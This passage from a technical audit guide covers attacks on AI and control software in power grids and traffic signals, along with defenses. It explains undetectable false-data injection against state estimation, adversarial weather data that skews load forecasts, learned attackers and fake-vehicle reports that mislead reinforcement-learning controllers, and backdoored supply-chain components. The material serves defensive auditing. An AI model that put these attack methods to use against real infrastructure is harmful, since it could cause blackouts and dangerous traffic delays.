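In the example, c = (0.1, 0) gives a = (0.1, 0, 0.1). The readings become 0.40, 0.10 and 0.33, and the estimate becomes (0.41, 0.09). The residual is still (−0.01, 0.01, 0.01), but the operator now sees 320 MW on the line between buses 1 and 2 instead of 220 MW. If the line's limit is 300 MW, the operator may reroute power to relieve an overload that doesn't exist. With c = (−0.1, 0), the same attack would make a real overload look harmless.

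The attacker has to know the current H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service and is normally available only to the control center. The attacker also has to alter several readings at once, and many meters are in guarded substations. In simulations on a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that setting one chosen state variable to a false value usually required altering the readings of 10 meters. They also note that experienced operators may notice something odd, and that the linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids. The proof establishes a weakness in the alarm, but the damage depends on what people and software do with the false estimate.

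Operators can prevent undetectable attacks by protecting enough meters. Bi and Zhang (2013) show in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that no undetectable attack can change the estimates of state variables that the protected meters alone determine. In the small example, any two meters determine both angles, so protecting two is enough. If only the first meter is protected, the attacker can still shift the estimate of x₂ undetected by changing the other two readings.

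Protecting the whole state requires securing at least as many meters as there are unknown variables, which can mean several hundred on a large grid. Bi and Zhang therefore developed methods to protect the most important variables first. An auditor can check the operator's choice of meters without running an attack, by deleting the rows of H that correspond to unprotected meters and calculating which variables the remaining rows determine.

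### False readings that fit too well

A newer kind of attack doesn't require H. The attacker trains a neural network on past readings and replaces the real readings with generated ones. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, tested three published methods of this kind on simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids. The usual residual check flagged 1 to 5 percent of the false readings, about as often as it flags real ones.

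The generated readings had a different flaw. Real meters have random errors, and a network trained to reproduce past readings tends to average these out, so its output is too consistent. The researchers measured this with the usual alarm statistic,

J = Σ rᵢ²/σᵢ²,

where rᵢ is the residual of reading i and σᵢ is the normal size of that meter's error. J should be close to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. On the 14-bus grid, which had 68 readings and 27 unknowns, its median was 40 for honest readings but only 2 to 10 for generated ones. The usual check looks only for values that are too high, above 57 in this case.

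Adding a lower threshold raised detection to between 89 and 99 percent, with false alarms on about 4 percent of honest readings. Detection fell to between 70 and 88 percent when the meter errors were correlated or did not follow a bell curve, as may happen on a real grid. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who know about the lower threshold. The threshold also does not help against a = Hc, which keeps the real meter errors and leaves J unchanged, so operators need protected meters as well.

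Operators that replace the least-squares calculation with a neural network should still compute the residual from the network's estimate. Otherwise they lose even the alarm for a single broken meter.

### Weather data and demand forecasts

A demand forecast depends heavily on temperature, and the operator often gets its weather data from outside sources. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) measured how far small changes to temperature data could move a neural network's forecast of Swiss demand. The study searched for the most harmful changes by repeatedly querying the model. Changes of at most 1°F (0.6°C) moved the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, and changes of up to 5°F (2.8°C) produced errors of more than 1,200 MW, while the altered temperatures still looked plausible. An attacker who could only query the model did about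 as well as one who knew its parameters.

On a grid like the Swiss one, a 1°F temperature error at the wrong hour could use up the whole 400 MW reserve from the earlier forecast example.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) estimated the cost of such errors. In a simulation, an operator scheduled its power stations a day ahead using forecasts that an attacker had pushed upward. Small changes to the temperature data added little cost, mostly for starting extra generators. Larger changes sometimes altered the schedule completely and raised costs by four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. In a separate 70-day test, the simulated operator had to cut off some customers on 19 or 22 days, depending on the method of attack.

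These figures probably overstate the danger to an operator that corrects its schedule during the day as meter readings arrive. Both experiments are also seven years old, and a current model may react more or less strongly. An auditor should repeat the test on the operator's own model.

The auditor can interpret the result by comparing it with past records. Suppose those records show that demand on winter evenings rises by about 80 MW for each degree of cooling. If the forecast rises by 90 MW when the auditor lowers every temperature by one degree, the model's response is reasonable, and the operator mainly needs a second source of weather data to catch false inputs. If the forecast rises by 500 MW, the model itself is at fault, and an ordinary thermometer error could do as much harm as an attack.

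### The N−1 rule and switching

Grid operators follow the *N−1 rule*, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Suppose two identical lines with a limit of 500 MW each carry 300 MW apiece to a city. Neither is overloaded, but the grid breaks the rule because losing one line would put 600 MW on the other. Under the rule, each line can carry at most 250 MW.

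On a grid with 1,000 elements, checking the rule takes 1,000 calculations, while checking every possible pair of losses would take 499,500. A cascade may involve far more than two losses. Operators therefore know much less about how their grid would cope with several failures at once than with one.

Switching can relieve an overload without starting another power station. In a hypothetical example, two wind farms each feed 300 MW into a substation, and two lines with a limit of 350 MW each lead out of it. The shorter line offers less resistance, so it carries 400 MW and the longer one 200 MW. If the operator splits the substation so that each wind farm feeds its own line, each line carries 300 MW and the overload disappears. But if one line then fails, its wind farm has no other route and the grid loses 300 MW at once.

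Researchers train AI agents to find such actions by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward for keeping the grid running. Many use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. *RL2Grid* (2025) describes the simulator's rules, which include limits on how much each line can carry, how fast generators can change their output, and how soon an agent can reconnect a line.

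RTE's competitions have tested robustness since 2020 by adding an opponent that disconnects lines. In the 2021 contest, the opponent attacked one line at a time, chosen from a list of ten, at moments the agents could not predict (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020), found that some agents trained against an opponent took preventive action before a line failed. These results are useful evidence about N−1 security, but they don't show how an agent would cope if several lines failed in a row.

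An opponent can also learn which power lines to attack. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trains one by rewarding it for reducing the grid agent's reward, then uses it to train the agent further.

### False inputs to a switching agent

An agent can receive wrong data even when every power line is sound. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested this case in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* to provide a way to measure the robustness that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires. They changed only the readings that reached a trained switching agent, not the simulated 14-bus grid itself. They averaged the results over 35 runs, each lasting up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks.

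They compared the following disturbances:

- random faults, in which a reading drops to zero or becomes inaccurate for half an hour on average
- small changes to all readings at every step, of at most 10 percent, calculated to make the agent's best action look worse
- a learned attacker that chooses when to strike, and can either make changes of up to 10 percent or replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number.

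| Disturbance | Survival time, compared with no disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20 percent chance of a new one at each step | About 95% | 6 |
| Small calculated changes at every step | More than 90% | 2 |
| Learned attacker | Less than 30% | 53 |

An auditor who ran only random faults would probably have passed this agent. The small calculated changes did even less harm, although they affected every reading at every step, so the learned attacker's advantage seems to lie in its timing and choice of targets. The grid also took longer to recover from the learned attacker, averaging almost four simulated days from its lowest point to the state closest to normal, compared with one to one and a half days under the other disturbances.

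The test was harsher than reality in two ways. A control center would normally reject a reading that suddenly jumps to an enormous value, and in the test no operator could refuse a strange proposal from the agent. But a real grid has many more readings to falsify than a 14-bus model. Tjhay and colleagues set no pass mark, leaving that to future work with decision-makers.

Newer agents rely less on learning alone. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) built one that searches ahead through possible sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. They conclude that pure reinforcement learning "is not sufficient" for reliable control. Their agent needed some rules from grid engineering, a yes-or-no reward, and a view of the grid restricted to line loads. The agent in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*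 (2026) uses a second neural network to predict which actions risk an overload and favors the safer ones. It balanced quality and speed well on three simulated grids, but more specialized methods did better on the large 118-bus grid.

If a screening network of this kind receives the same false readings as the agent, it may approve the action those readings were designed to provoke, so it is not an independent safeguard. An auditor should check that something else, such as a conventional power-flow calculation that uses protected readings, can still block the action.

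### What formal verification can guarantee

*Formal verification* proves a limit on a neural network's error for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Its main use on the grid is to check neural networks that approximate power-flow calculations. Operators may want these approximations because the exact calculations are slow.

Suppose a line carries half of a region's demand d, which ranges from 600 to 1,000 MW. A very small network estimates the flow as

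0.5d + 0.4 × max(0, d − 900).

If all the test cases have a demand d below 900 MW, the measured error is zero. The verifier checks both states of the max function. The error is zero when d is at most 900 MW and 0.4(d − 900) when d is larger, so the guaranteed worst case is 40 MW, at a demand of 1,000 MW.

Many neural networks consist of units that output either zero (off) or their input (on). The verifier gives each unit a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Finding the largest error is then a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of optimization problem. With 50 units, there are about 10¹⁵ on-off combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without trying them, but the work still grows quickly with network size.

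Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, were the first to apply the method to power systems. On grids of up to 162 buses, they determined which ranges of inputs a network would classify as safe, for instance under the N−1 rule, and found adversarial inputs that it misclassified. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, extended the method to networks that choose generator settings on grids of up to 300 buses. The guaranteed worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst case found by ordinary testing. It occurred at the edges of the training range, as in the small example. Training the network on a wider range than it would need in use made the worst case less severe.

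Those proofs become harder when they include the full, nonlinear equations for alternating current. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, calculated error limits against these equations on grids of 14 to 200 buses. Their limits were often much tighter than those from a leading commercial solver. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that exact methods still work only for moderately sized networks with linear constraints. It instead uses faster, approximate limits while training the network.

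An approximate limit can be much higher than the true worst case. If the network's error must not exceed 100 MW and the verifier can prove only that it stays below 400 MW, the result is inconclusive. The auditor then needs a tighter proof or an input that causes an error above 100 MW.

Every such proof depends on its description of the grid. If a line goes out of service and the proof didn't allow for that, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't protect against false measurements, since a neural network can calculate the flows accurately from wrong readings.

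### Two blackouts that AI did not cause

Real blackouts are a good source of test scenarios because they involve combinations of failures that designers rarely think of. AI did not cause either of the two blackouts described here.

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power. The blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its lines. The utility's alarm software stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. without its operators noticing. Between about 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Power moved to other lines and overloaded them, and soon after 4 p.m. the failure spread across the region.

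The regional coordinator could not see the danger either, because its state estimation was out of use for much of the afternoon. The problem began when the estimator did not receive data showing that a line was out of service. In the three-bus example, suppose the line between buses 1 and 2 disconnects while generation and demand at every bus stay the same. The readings change from roughly 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.5, −0.1 and 0. If H still includes the line, the length of the residual rises to 0.35, more than ten times the threshold. The alarm correctly signals a mismatch between the readings and the grid model, but it doesn't show the operator that the error is in the model rather than the meters.

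The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 was much faster. The direct cause was excessive voltage, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found several contributing factors and no single root cause. Some of these factors involved *reactive power*, which moves back and forth in the grid without delivering energy. Too much of it raises the voltage, and lightly loaded lines produce more of it than they absorb. Many Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have.

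Operators had also just dealt with a series of oscillations. Their measures worked but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Generators then began to disconnect to avoid damage. The grid lost 355 MW in Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and another 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Each loss pushed the voltage higher. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this could not stop a failure caused by excessive voltage. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the blackout was complete at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the loss in Granada.

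Spanish government investigators also ruled out a cyberattack as the cause after analyzing 133 gigabytes of data from the system operator and power plants, according to Modern Power Systems.

According to the operators' calculations, the grid had satisfied the N−1 rule all morning. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), explained that its daily calculations assumed every generator would meet its obligations. A test of an AI tool that uses the same assumption would miss the same danger. An agent like that of Zetto and colleagues, which receives only line loads, would have had even less warning. The lines were lightly loaded, so it might well have treated the grid as unusually safe.

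### What an audit should run

The auditor needs a copy of the operator's software connected to a simulator, with no path back to the live grid. Replaying recorded data is a good start because it shows what the tool would have recommended at each moment. But once the tool recommends an action the operators did not take, the later recordings no longer apply, and the simulator has to calculate what would have happened.

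| Scenario | What the auditor changes in the copy | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent false readings | Adds errors of the form Hc, using only unprotected meters | Alarms, and switching actions that cause an overload |
| Generated readings | Replaces real readings with a neural network's output | Share caught by an upper and a lower threshold |
| False weather data | Shifts temperatures by 1, 3 and 5 degrees | Forecast error compared with the reserve |
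| Ohio, 2003 | Stops the alarms and hides the loss of one line, then removes three more | Time until staff notice; what the tool recommends meanwhile |
| Spain, 2025 | Removes 2,000 MW of generation in 20 seconds while some generators ignore their voltage duties | Whether the tool's actions raise or lower the voltage |

The auditor should judge the attack scenarios mainly by the decisions they lead to. A false reading that moves the estimate by 100 MW may change nothing on a night of low demand, while one of 20 MW may lead to a harmful switching action when a line is close to its limit. Each scenario is therefore worth repeating at several levels of demand. The auditor should also vary the historical scenarios, since a supplier could tune its tool to pass the exact events of 2003 and 2025.

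The auditor should also measure how quickly the control room can manage without the AI. The fallback works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to switch < time until damage.

Suppose a line can carry an overload for 10 minutes before it disconnects, and the switching tool freezes. Staff take 1 minute to notice, 6 minutes to work out another solution with ordinary power-flow software, and 2 minutes to carry it out, so they finish with a minute to spare. If the tool shows an outdated recommendation instead of an error message, they may need 4 minutes to notice, and the line would disconnect before they finish.

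These times should come from unannounced drills in a training simulator, including some on night shifts, and the slowest times matter more than the average. The drills are especially important for an automatic system like the one at Swissgrid, where operators activated control energy by hand for decades, because people who join after the change will have had little practice doing so.

In Spain, operators connected shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and even well-drilled operators could not have connected the rest in time. When damage can occur within seconds, the fallback has to be automatic, and it needs its own test. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the generators' automatic disconnections that day broke the applicable requirements, so equipment meant to limit the damage helped spread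 it.

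## Traffic: false vehicle data, broken sensors and abnormal demand

### How adaptive signals work and where AI times them

The simplest traffic signals use fixed green times for each part of the day. Older adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS collect detector readings from a whole network and send new timings back to each junction, so a fault in the central system can disrupt coordination over a large area. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward controllers at each junction that set the signals from local readings.

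AI already times traffic signals on public roads, mostly on a small scale. By August 2026, AI agents were timing signals at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district, using navigation data and roadside video, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口* (2026). Delays at the main junctions reportedly fell by more than 15 percent on average, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in traffic may explain part of the drop. Another system, at 19 junctions in Haidian district, lengthens a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when the junction is congested, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯* (2026). In October, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) still called Beijing's AI signals a pilot. In the United States, the City of West Allis in Wisconsin announced in September 2026 that it was using AI-based timing to cope with the rebuilding of an interstate highway.

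### Max-pressure control

One adaptive rule, max-pressure control, is simple enough to work through by hand. It is not AI in itself, but some learned controllers build on it. A *phase* is a set of movements that can safely have a green light together. For each movement from road l to road m, the controller calculates a weight,

w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) x(m,p),

where x(l,m) is the number of vehicles waiting to go from l to m. The sum runs over every road p that drivers can take after m, and r(m,p) is the share of them who take it. The pressure of a phase is

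P = Σ c(l,m) w(l,m),

summed over the movements in the phase, where c(l,m) is the rate at which vehicles can cross on green. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green, and the controller repeats the calculation at regular intervals. Subtracting the queue ahead discourages it from sending vehicles into a road that is already full.

The rule comes from radio networks, where engineers used it from 1992 to decide which links should transmit. In 2013 the engineer Pravin Varaiya proved that it keeps a road network's queues bounded under any demand that some signal control could handle. His proof assumes that queues take up no space, that the share of vehicles making each turn is fixed and known, and that the vehicle counts are correct.

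Suppose phases A and B each serve one movement, with equal crossing rates, so only the queues matter. Phase A has 12 vehicles waiting and 4 on the road ahead, which gives it a pressure of 12 − 4 = 8. Phase B has 9 waiting and 3 ahead, for a pressure of 9 − 3 = 6, so A gets the green. If B's count of waiting vehicles includes three more that do not exist, its pressure rises to 12 − 3 = 9 and B gets the green instead.

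The harm depends on how busy the junction is. In heavy traffic, A's queue grows by up to about three vehicles before A gets the green back. Late at night, two real cars would give A a pressure of 2, which is less than the 3 that the false vehicles give B. The two cars would wait at a red light at an otherwise empty junction until more cars joined them or B's maximum green time ran out.

A broken sensor can have the same effect as an attacker's false data. If the detectors miss a quarter of the vehicles waiting at A, its pressure falls to 9 − 4 = 5, and B gets the green light.

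### One false vehicle at a connected junction

Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and a signal controller can use these messages instead of detectors in the road. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) analyzed I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6 percent in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California.

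The researchers assumed a single attacker with a valid digital certificate, who could send false reports only about her own vehicle's movements. They first tried every possible false report on simulated snapshots of traffic to find the worst case. They then simulated a real junction, using an hour of traffic they filmed there, and gave the attacker only seconds to choose each report. The table shows the average increase in total delay over three one-hour runs.

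| Share of vehicles connected | Default planning | Longer-range planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 5% |
| 75% | 62% | 182% |
| 50% | 64% | 193% |
| 25% | 46% | 133% |

Because roadside computers were slow, I-SIG by default planned only a short way ahead, which gave one vehicle too much influence. Planning further ahead nearly solved the problem when every vehicle was connected. When fewer were connected, the software had to infer the unconnected vehicles from the connected ones, so a false report could make it infer a queue that did not exist. Turning lanes then overflowed and blocked the lanes beside them. In the worst jam, 22 percent of vehicles took over seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

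One false vehicle added 16 to 19 vehicle-hours of delay per hour under default planning, and 41 to 55 under longer-range planning with partial uptake. These figures describe one early design, but the weakness is more general, because a certificate proves who sent a message without proving that the message is true. Chen and colleagues therefore suggested comparing vehicle reports with sensors that an attacker cannot easily control, such as the detectors under the stop line. Shen, Wan and colleagues took up this approach in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*.

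### False reports to a learned controller

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) tested a controller trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated junction in Cologne. The controller used the reported queues and waiting times to choose one of eight signal phases every ten seconds. The attacker could only add false vehicles to the two lanes on which she approached the junction. The average wait rose from 5.3 seconds to 15.4 with ten false vehicles per lane and to 27.2 with twenty, an increase of roughly half a second per false vehicle.

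Adding ten false vehicles per lane cut the average wait on the attacker's approach from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds and raised it on the other three approaches from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. When attackers could only exaggerate their own queue, one who knew nothing about the controller did about as much harm as one who had its internal parameters. Secrecy therefore gave this controller almost no protection, although it may slow down someone trying to deceive a tax model.

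The attack increased waits proportionally more on quiet roads, as in the late-night example. With twenty false vehicles per lane, it multiplied the average wait by 7.1 when demand was 20 percent below normal and by 3.2 when demand was 20 percent above normal.

Fixed timing produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction, so the controller did better under attack than the fixed plan did without an attack. But the fixed plan may have been a poor one, so this result may not be a reason to rule out returning to fixed timing. Al Asif and colleagues cite a field trial in which a version of max-pressure control reduced travel times by only 4 percent compared with an optimized fixed plan. An auditor should compare the controller with the plan the city would fall back on.

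### Missing sensors

Fixed timing looks much better when many sensors fail. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 junctions in Jinan, China, and removed the data from one or two of the four directions. They also tested a program that reconstructs the missing readings from the remaining ones. Fixed timing needs no sensors, so its average travel time stayed at 428 seconds throughout.

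| Data missing | Max-pressure variant | Same, with reconstruction | Learned controller | Same, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 352 s | 315 s | 552 s | 400 s |
| 50% | 1,060 s | 432 s | 1,046 s | 867 s |

With half the data missing, even the best combination only matched fixed timing. On another set of Jinan traffic it did far worse, at 912 seconds against 369. The reconstruction program also needs another system to detect the fault first.

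These results support a rule that returns a junction to fixed timing once a certain share of its sensors has failed. A straight line between the two max-pressure results crosses 428 seconds at about 28 percent missing. The true curve may bend, so the auditor should test several shares between the two tested. The learned controller without reconstruction was worse than fixed timing at 25 percent, so its threshold must be lower.

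Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, seem to contradict this. They tested learned controllers on 10 simulated networks under 33 changed conditions. Failed detectors did the least harm of the sensing problems they tried, even with up to 70 percent of lanes affected. However, their detectors failed lane by lane at random, while Li and colleagues removed whole directions, so that a controller could not detect any traffic from the west, for example. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) offers a likely explanation, finding that lasting blind spots, such as the area hidden by a truck, misled a signal controller more than random gaps that hid a similar number of vehicles. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) adds that the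 share of vehicles missed on each faulty lane mattered more than the number of faulty lanes. A claim about "20 percent of sensors missing" therefore needs to specify which sensors are missing and how they fail.

The most harmful change in *Sim2Signal* was a delay of 20 to 60 seconds between the controller's command and the lights switching. Methods that predicted what traffic would be like when the lights switched removed most of this harm. Remedies for failed sensors were much less reliable, and in some cases traffic was worse with even the best remedy than with none. An auditor should test each safeguard both with and without the fault it is meant to correct.

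### Unfamiliar traffic, evacuations and closed roads

According to *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), few studies have tested how well learned controllers handle systematic shifts in demand or differences between weekday and weekend traffic. The paper examines such changes using hourly traffic counts from Kuwait.

Training on varied traffic seems to help. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller trained on one pattern of trips handled similar patterns well but did worse on very different ones. One trained on many patterns still beat actuated control, in which detectors extend or end each green light. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) found that controllers need training on demand surges, incidents and sensor failures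 to handle them later. *EvoSignal* (2026) used a language model to design control programs. These worked on other road networks without adjustment but did not consistently keep their advantage in heavier traffic.

There is less evidence on evacuations and closed roads. Al Rafi and colleagues leave lane closures to future work, and *Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks With Stochastic Demand* (2025) notes that maximum traffic flows in an evacuation may differ substantially from normal ones. Most drivers may also want to leave in the same direction, which would make the usual estimates of how many vehicles turn each way at a junction wrong.

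A road closure could mislead a max-pressure controller. Suppose a burst water main closes the road ahead of phase A. The detectors beyond the closure register an empty road, so A's pressure rises to 12 − 0 = 12. The controller keeps giving A the green although its drivers cannot move, while B's queue waits. Versions of the rule that allow for limited road space would not help, because the closed road appears to have plenty of space. The state estimator in Ohio had a similar problem in 2003, when its model still included a disconnected line. To test for this, the auditor closes a road in the simulator without updating the controller's map.

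### The conflict monitor

Timing software usually only requests a phase. The signal controller in the roadside cabinet enforces the minimum and maximum green times, and inserts the yellow light and a short all-red period between phases. A separate device, the *conflict monitor*, checks for conflicting greens. The monitor overrides the controller if it detects an unsafe condition, according to *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from MARC, the Kansas City region's planning council. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* specifies that signals in Texas should then flash red in every direction.

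False vehicle data can delay traffic by turning the light green for the wrong street, but it cannot give two crossing streets a green light at the same time. In a nine-hour test by Li and colleagues with real roadside sensors, AI software recommended the phases, while the commercial signal controller kept its own phase and timing limits.

The monitor does not cover every fault. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* notes that strong winds or accidents can turn a signal head so that the wrong street sees its green. Connected cars may display the signal on the dashboard, and the Florida Department of Transportation's *conflict monitor status* message reports when this display and the roadside lights disagree. An auditor should also confirm that the AI cannot shorten the yellow or all-red periods.

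Traffic delays can be fatal. Many junctions can give an approaching ambulance an early green light, but this helps little if the ambulance is stuck behind an overflowing turning lane. In the worst jam that Chen and colleagues simulated, an ambulance could have been delayed as long as the cars around it. A queue that reaches back onto a railway crossing or a highway can also cause a collision, even if the signals never give conflicting traffic a green light at the same time.

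Flashing red is safe but slow, and Jefferson County leaves a junction flashing until a technician repairs it. Auditors can ask for the monitors' test records. WSDOT, Washington State's transportation department, has a test method for the monitor supplied with each controller cabinet.

### What an audit should measure

As with grid software, the tests belong on a copy connected to a simulator. To measure the effect of false data, the auditor adds k false vehicles and calculates

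extra delay per falsified vehicle = (total delay with them − total delay without them)/k.

Suppose 1,500 vehicles an hour pass through a junction, and five false ones raise the average delay from 30 to 42 seconds. The extra delay is 1,500 × 12 = 18,000 seconds, or five vehicle-hours, which is one vehicle-hour per false vehicle. The auditor should repeat the test with different numbers of false vehicles, because one more can change the result abruptly. In the max-pressure example, two false vehicles only bring B level with A, and a third gives B the green. The auditor should also report the delay on the worst-affected approach separately, since an average would have hidden which vehicles the attack in Cologne delayed.

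Recovery time starts when the false data stop or the sensor works again, and ends when queues return to normal. It is roughly

recovery time = extra vehicles in the queue/(vehicles the junction can serve per hour − arrivals per hour).

If a junction can handle 1,800 vehicles an hour and 1,600 arrive, it clears a backlog of 60 extra vehicles in 60/200 of an hour, or 18 minutes. If 1,750 arrive each hour, it takes 72 minutes. A midday test could therefore make the system look much more resilient than it would be at rush hour. The auditor should also send a simulated ambulance through the junction during the disruption and record how long it is delayed.

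To test the effect of missing sensors, the auditor removes 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of them, first at random and then by whole approaches, and compares the delay with that of the city's fixed plan. The operator might claim that the AI does no worse than the fixed plan with up to 20 percent of detectors missing, and that the junction returns to fixed timing within three minutes if more fail. The tests should include detectors that report an empty road instead of an error, since the system may not detect that they have failed. They should also include a detector that fails and recovers every few minutes, because this could make the junction switch back and forth between the AI and the fixed plan.

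The fixed plan also needs to be tested on current traffic. If engineers last updated it before a new hospital or shopping center opened nearby, switching back to it may only replace one long queue with another.

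## Attacks through data feeds, software suppliers and language-model assistants

A fraud model or a traffic controller can pass every test of its responses and still lead to wrong decisions, because people can change the data, files and settings around it. The benefit-fraud model, for example, flags claims that score 0.70 or more. Suppose the software keeps this cut-off in a settings file, and a clerk raises it to 0.80, processes a relative's claim that scores 0.74, and changes it back five minutes later. The relative's claim is not flagged, although the model has scored every claim correctly, and the month's statistics hardly change.

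### From the data source to the decision

An auditor can look for such weak points by following one case from the first record to the final decision. At each step, the auditor asks who could change something and who would notice.

| Link | What could go wrong | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Source record, such as a landlord register | Someone edits a rent before the agency collects it | Who can write to the register; a sample of entries against signed leases |
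| Transfer to the agency | Someone alters the file, or half of it never arrives | Record counts, totals and digital signatures at both ends |
| Input software | An update changes how the software treats a blank field | Inputs recalculated for a sample of cases |
| Pre-trained components and software libraries | A supplier delivers a component with harmful code or a backdoor | Origin and version of every component |
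| Model file | Someone replaces the version that passed the tests | Whether the running file matches the tested one |
| Cut-off and other settings | Someone changes them briefly | Who can change them; flags recomputed from saved scores |
| Case queue and decision | Someone deletes a flag or closes a case unread | Flags matched with case outcomes |
| Logs | An administrator erases the record of a change | Whether people who can change the system can also edit its logs |

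The auditor compares model files using a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that software calculates from each file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the test, but not that it was harmless to begin with. Similarly, a digital signature proves who sent a data file, but not that its contents are true. At the connected junction, for example, a valid certificate did not guarantee that a vehicle's reports were true.

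The auditor can catch the clerk by listing every claim that scored 0.70 or more and looking for any without a flag. The relative's claim will be on the list even if the clerk has erased the log entry, provided she can't edit the saved scores. Requiring a second person to approve each change to the cut-off would have made the fraud harder.

Agencies rarely build every component of their software. A program that reads scanned leases may use a pre-trained model from a public website and dozens of free software libraries. In a *supply-chain attack*, someone corrupts one of these components and so reaches every organization that installs it. Some model file formats can run code as soon as a computer opens them, so a malicious file can do damage before anyone uses the model. The AI Act calls for measures against poisoned components, but the cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 is still a draft. Meanwhile,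 an auditor can ask for a full list of components and compare a sample of it with what the agency has installed.

If a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the agency cannot hash the model file to check for changes. It can instead submit the same 200 invented claims every morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. A difference means someone has changed the model or the software around it. This check would probably miss a backdoor, since the 200 claims are unlikely to contain the trigger.

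### Access to the IRS's data and logs

TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) examined the Enterprise Data Platform, a cloud system that holds more than 360 million records on individual taxpayers. The IRS intends the platform to support new models for choosing cases, so anyone who can alter its data might affect whom the IRS audits.

Fourteen accounts on the platform had privileged access, which allows users to change settings and install software. IRS policy requires such accounts to go through a control system that logs what their users do. That system can't manage accounts on the Treasury's cloud, where the platform runs, so it covered none of the 14. The Treasury's security center was supposed to monitor them instead, but the IRS could not produce evidence that it had. One privileged account without approved access had been used to log in after an administrative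 error.

Some other users kept their access after the IRS withdrew their permission, because the platform team never received the automatic notices. TIGTA found no sign in the logs that these users had looked at taxpayer records without authorization. The report shows an opportunity for tampering but no actual case, though the lack of monitoring makes tampering harder to rule out. The IRS agreed with all the recommendations and introduced a dashboard to monitor the privileged accounts in October 2025.

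Logs help only if someone collects them. According to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, TIGTA found in an August 2026 report that the IRS's central log store did not include logs from a system that tracks laptops and other equipment. The IRS had moved that system to the cloud in November 2024, and the staff in charge of the log store did not know the system existed. An auditor can look for the same gap by listing every system between the data source and the decision and checking which ones send their logs to the central store.

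Outsiders can't see the full extent of these problems because GAO made four new recommendations on the IRS's access controls and security management in a separate report that it restricted to official use.

### Unfixed flaws and the surge in discoveries

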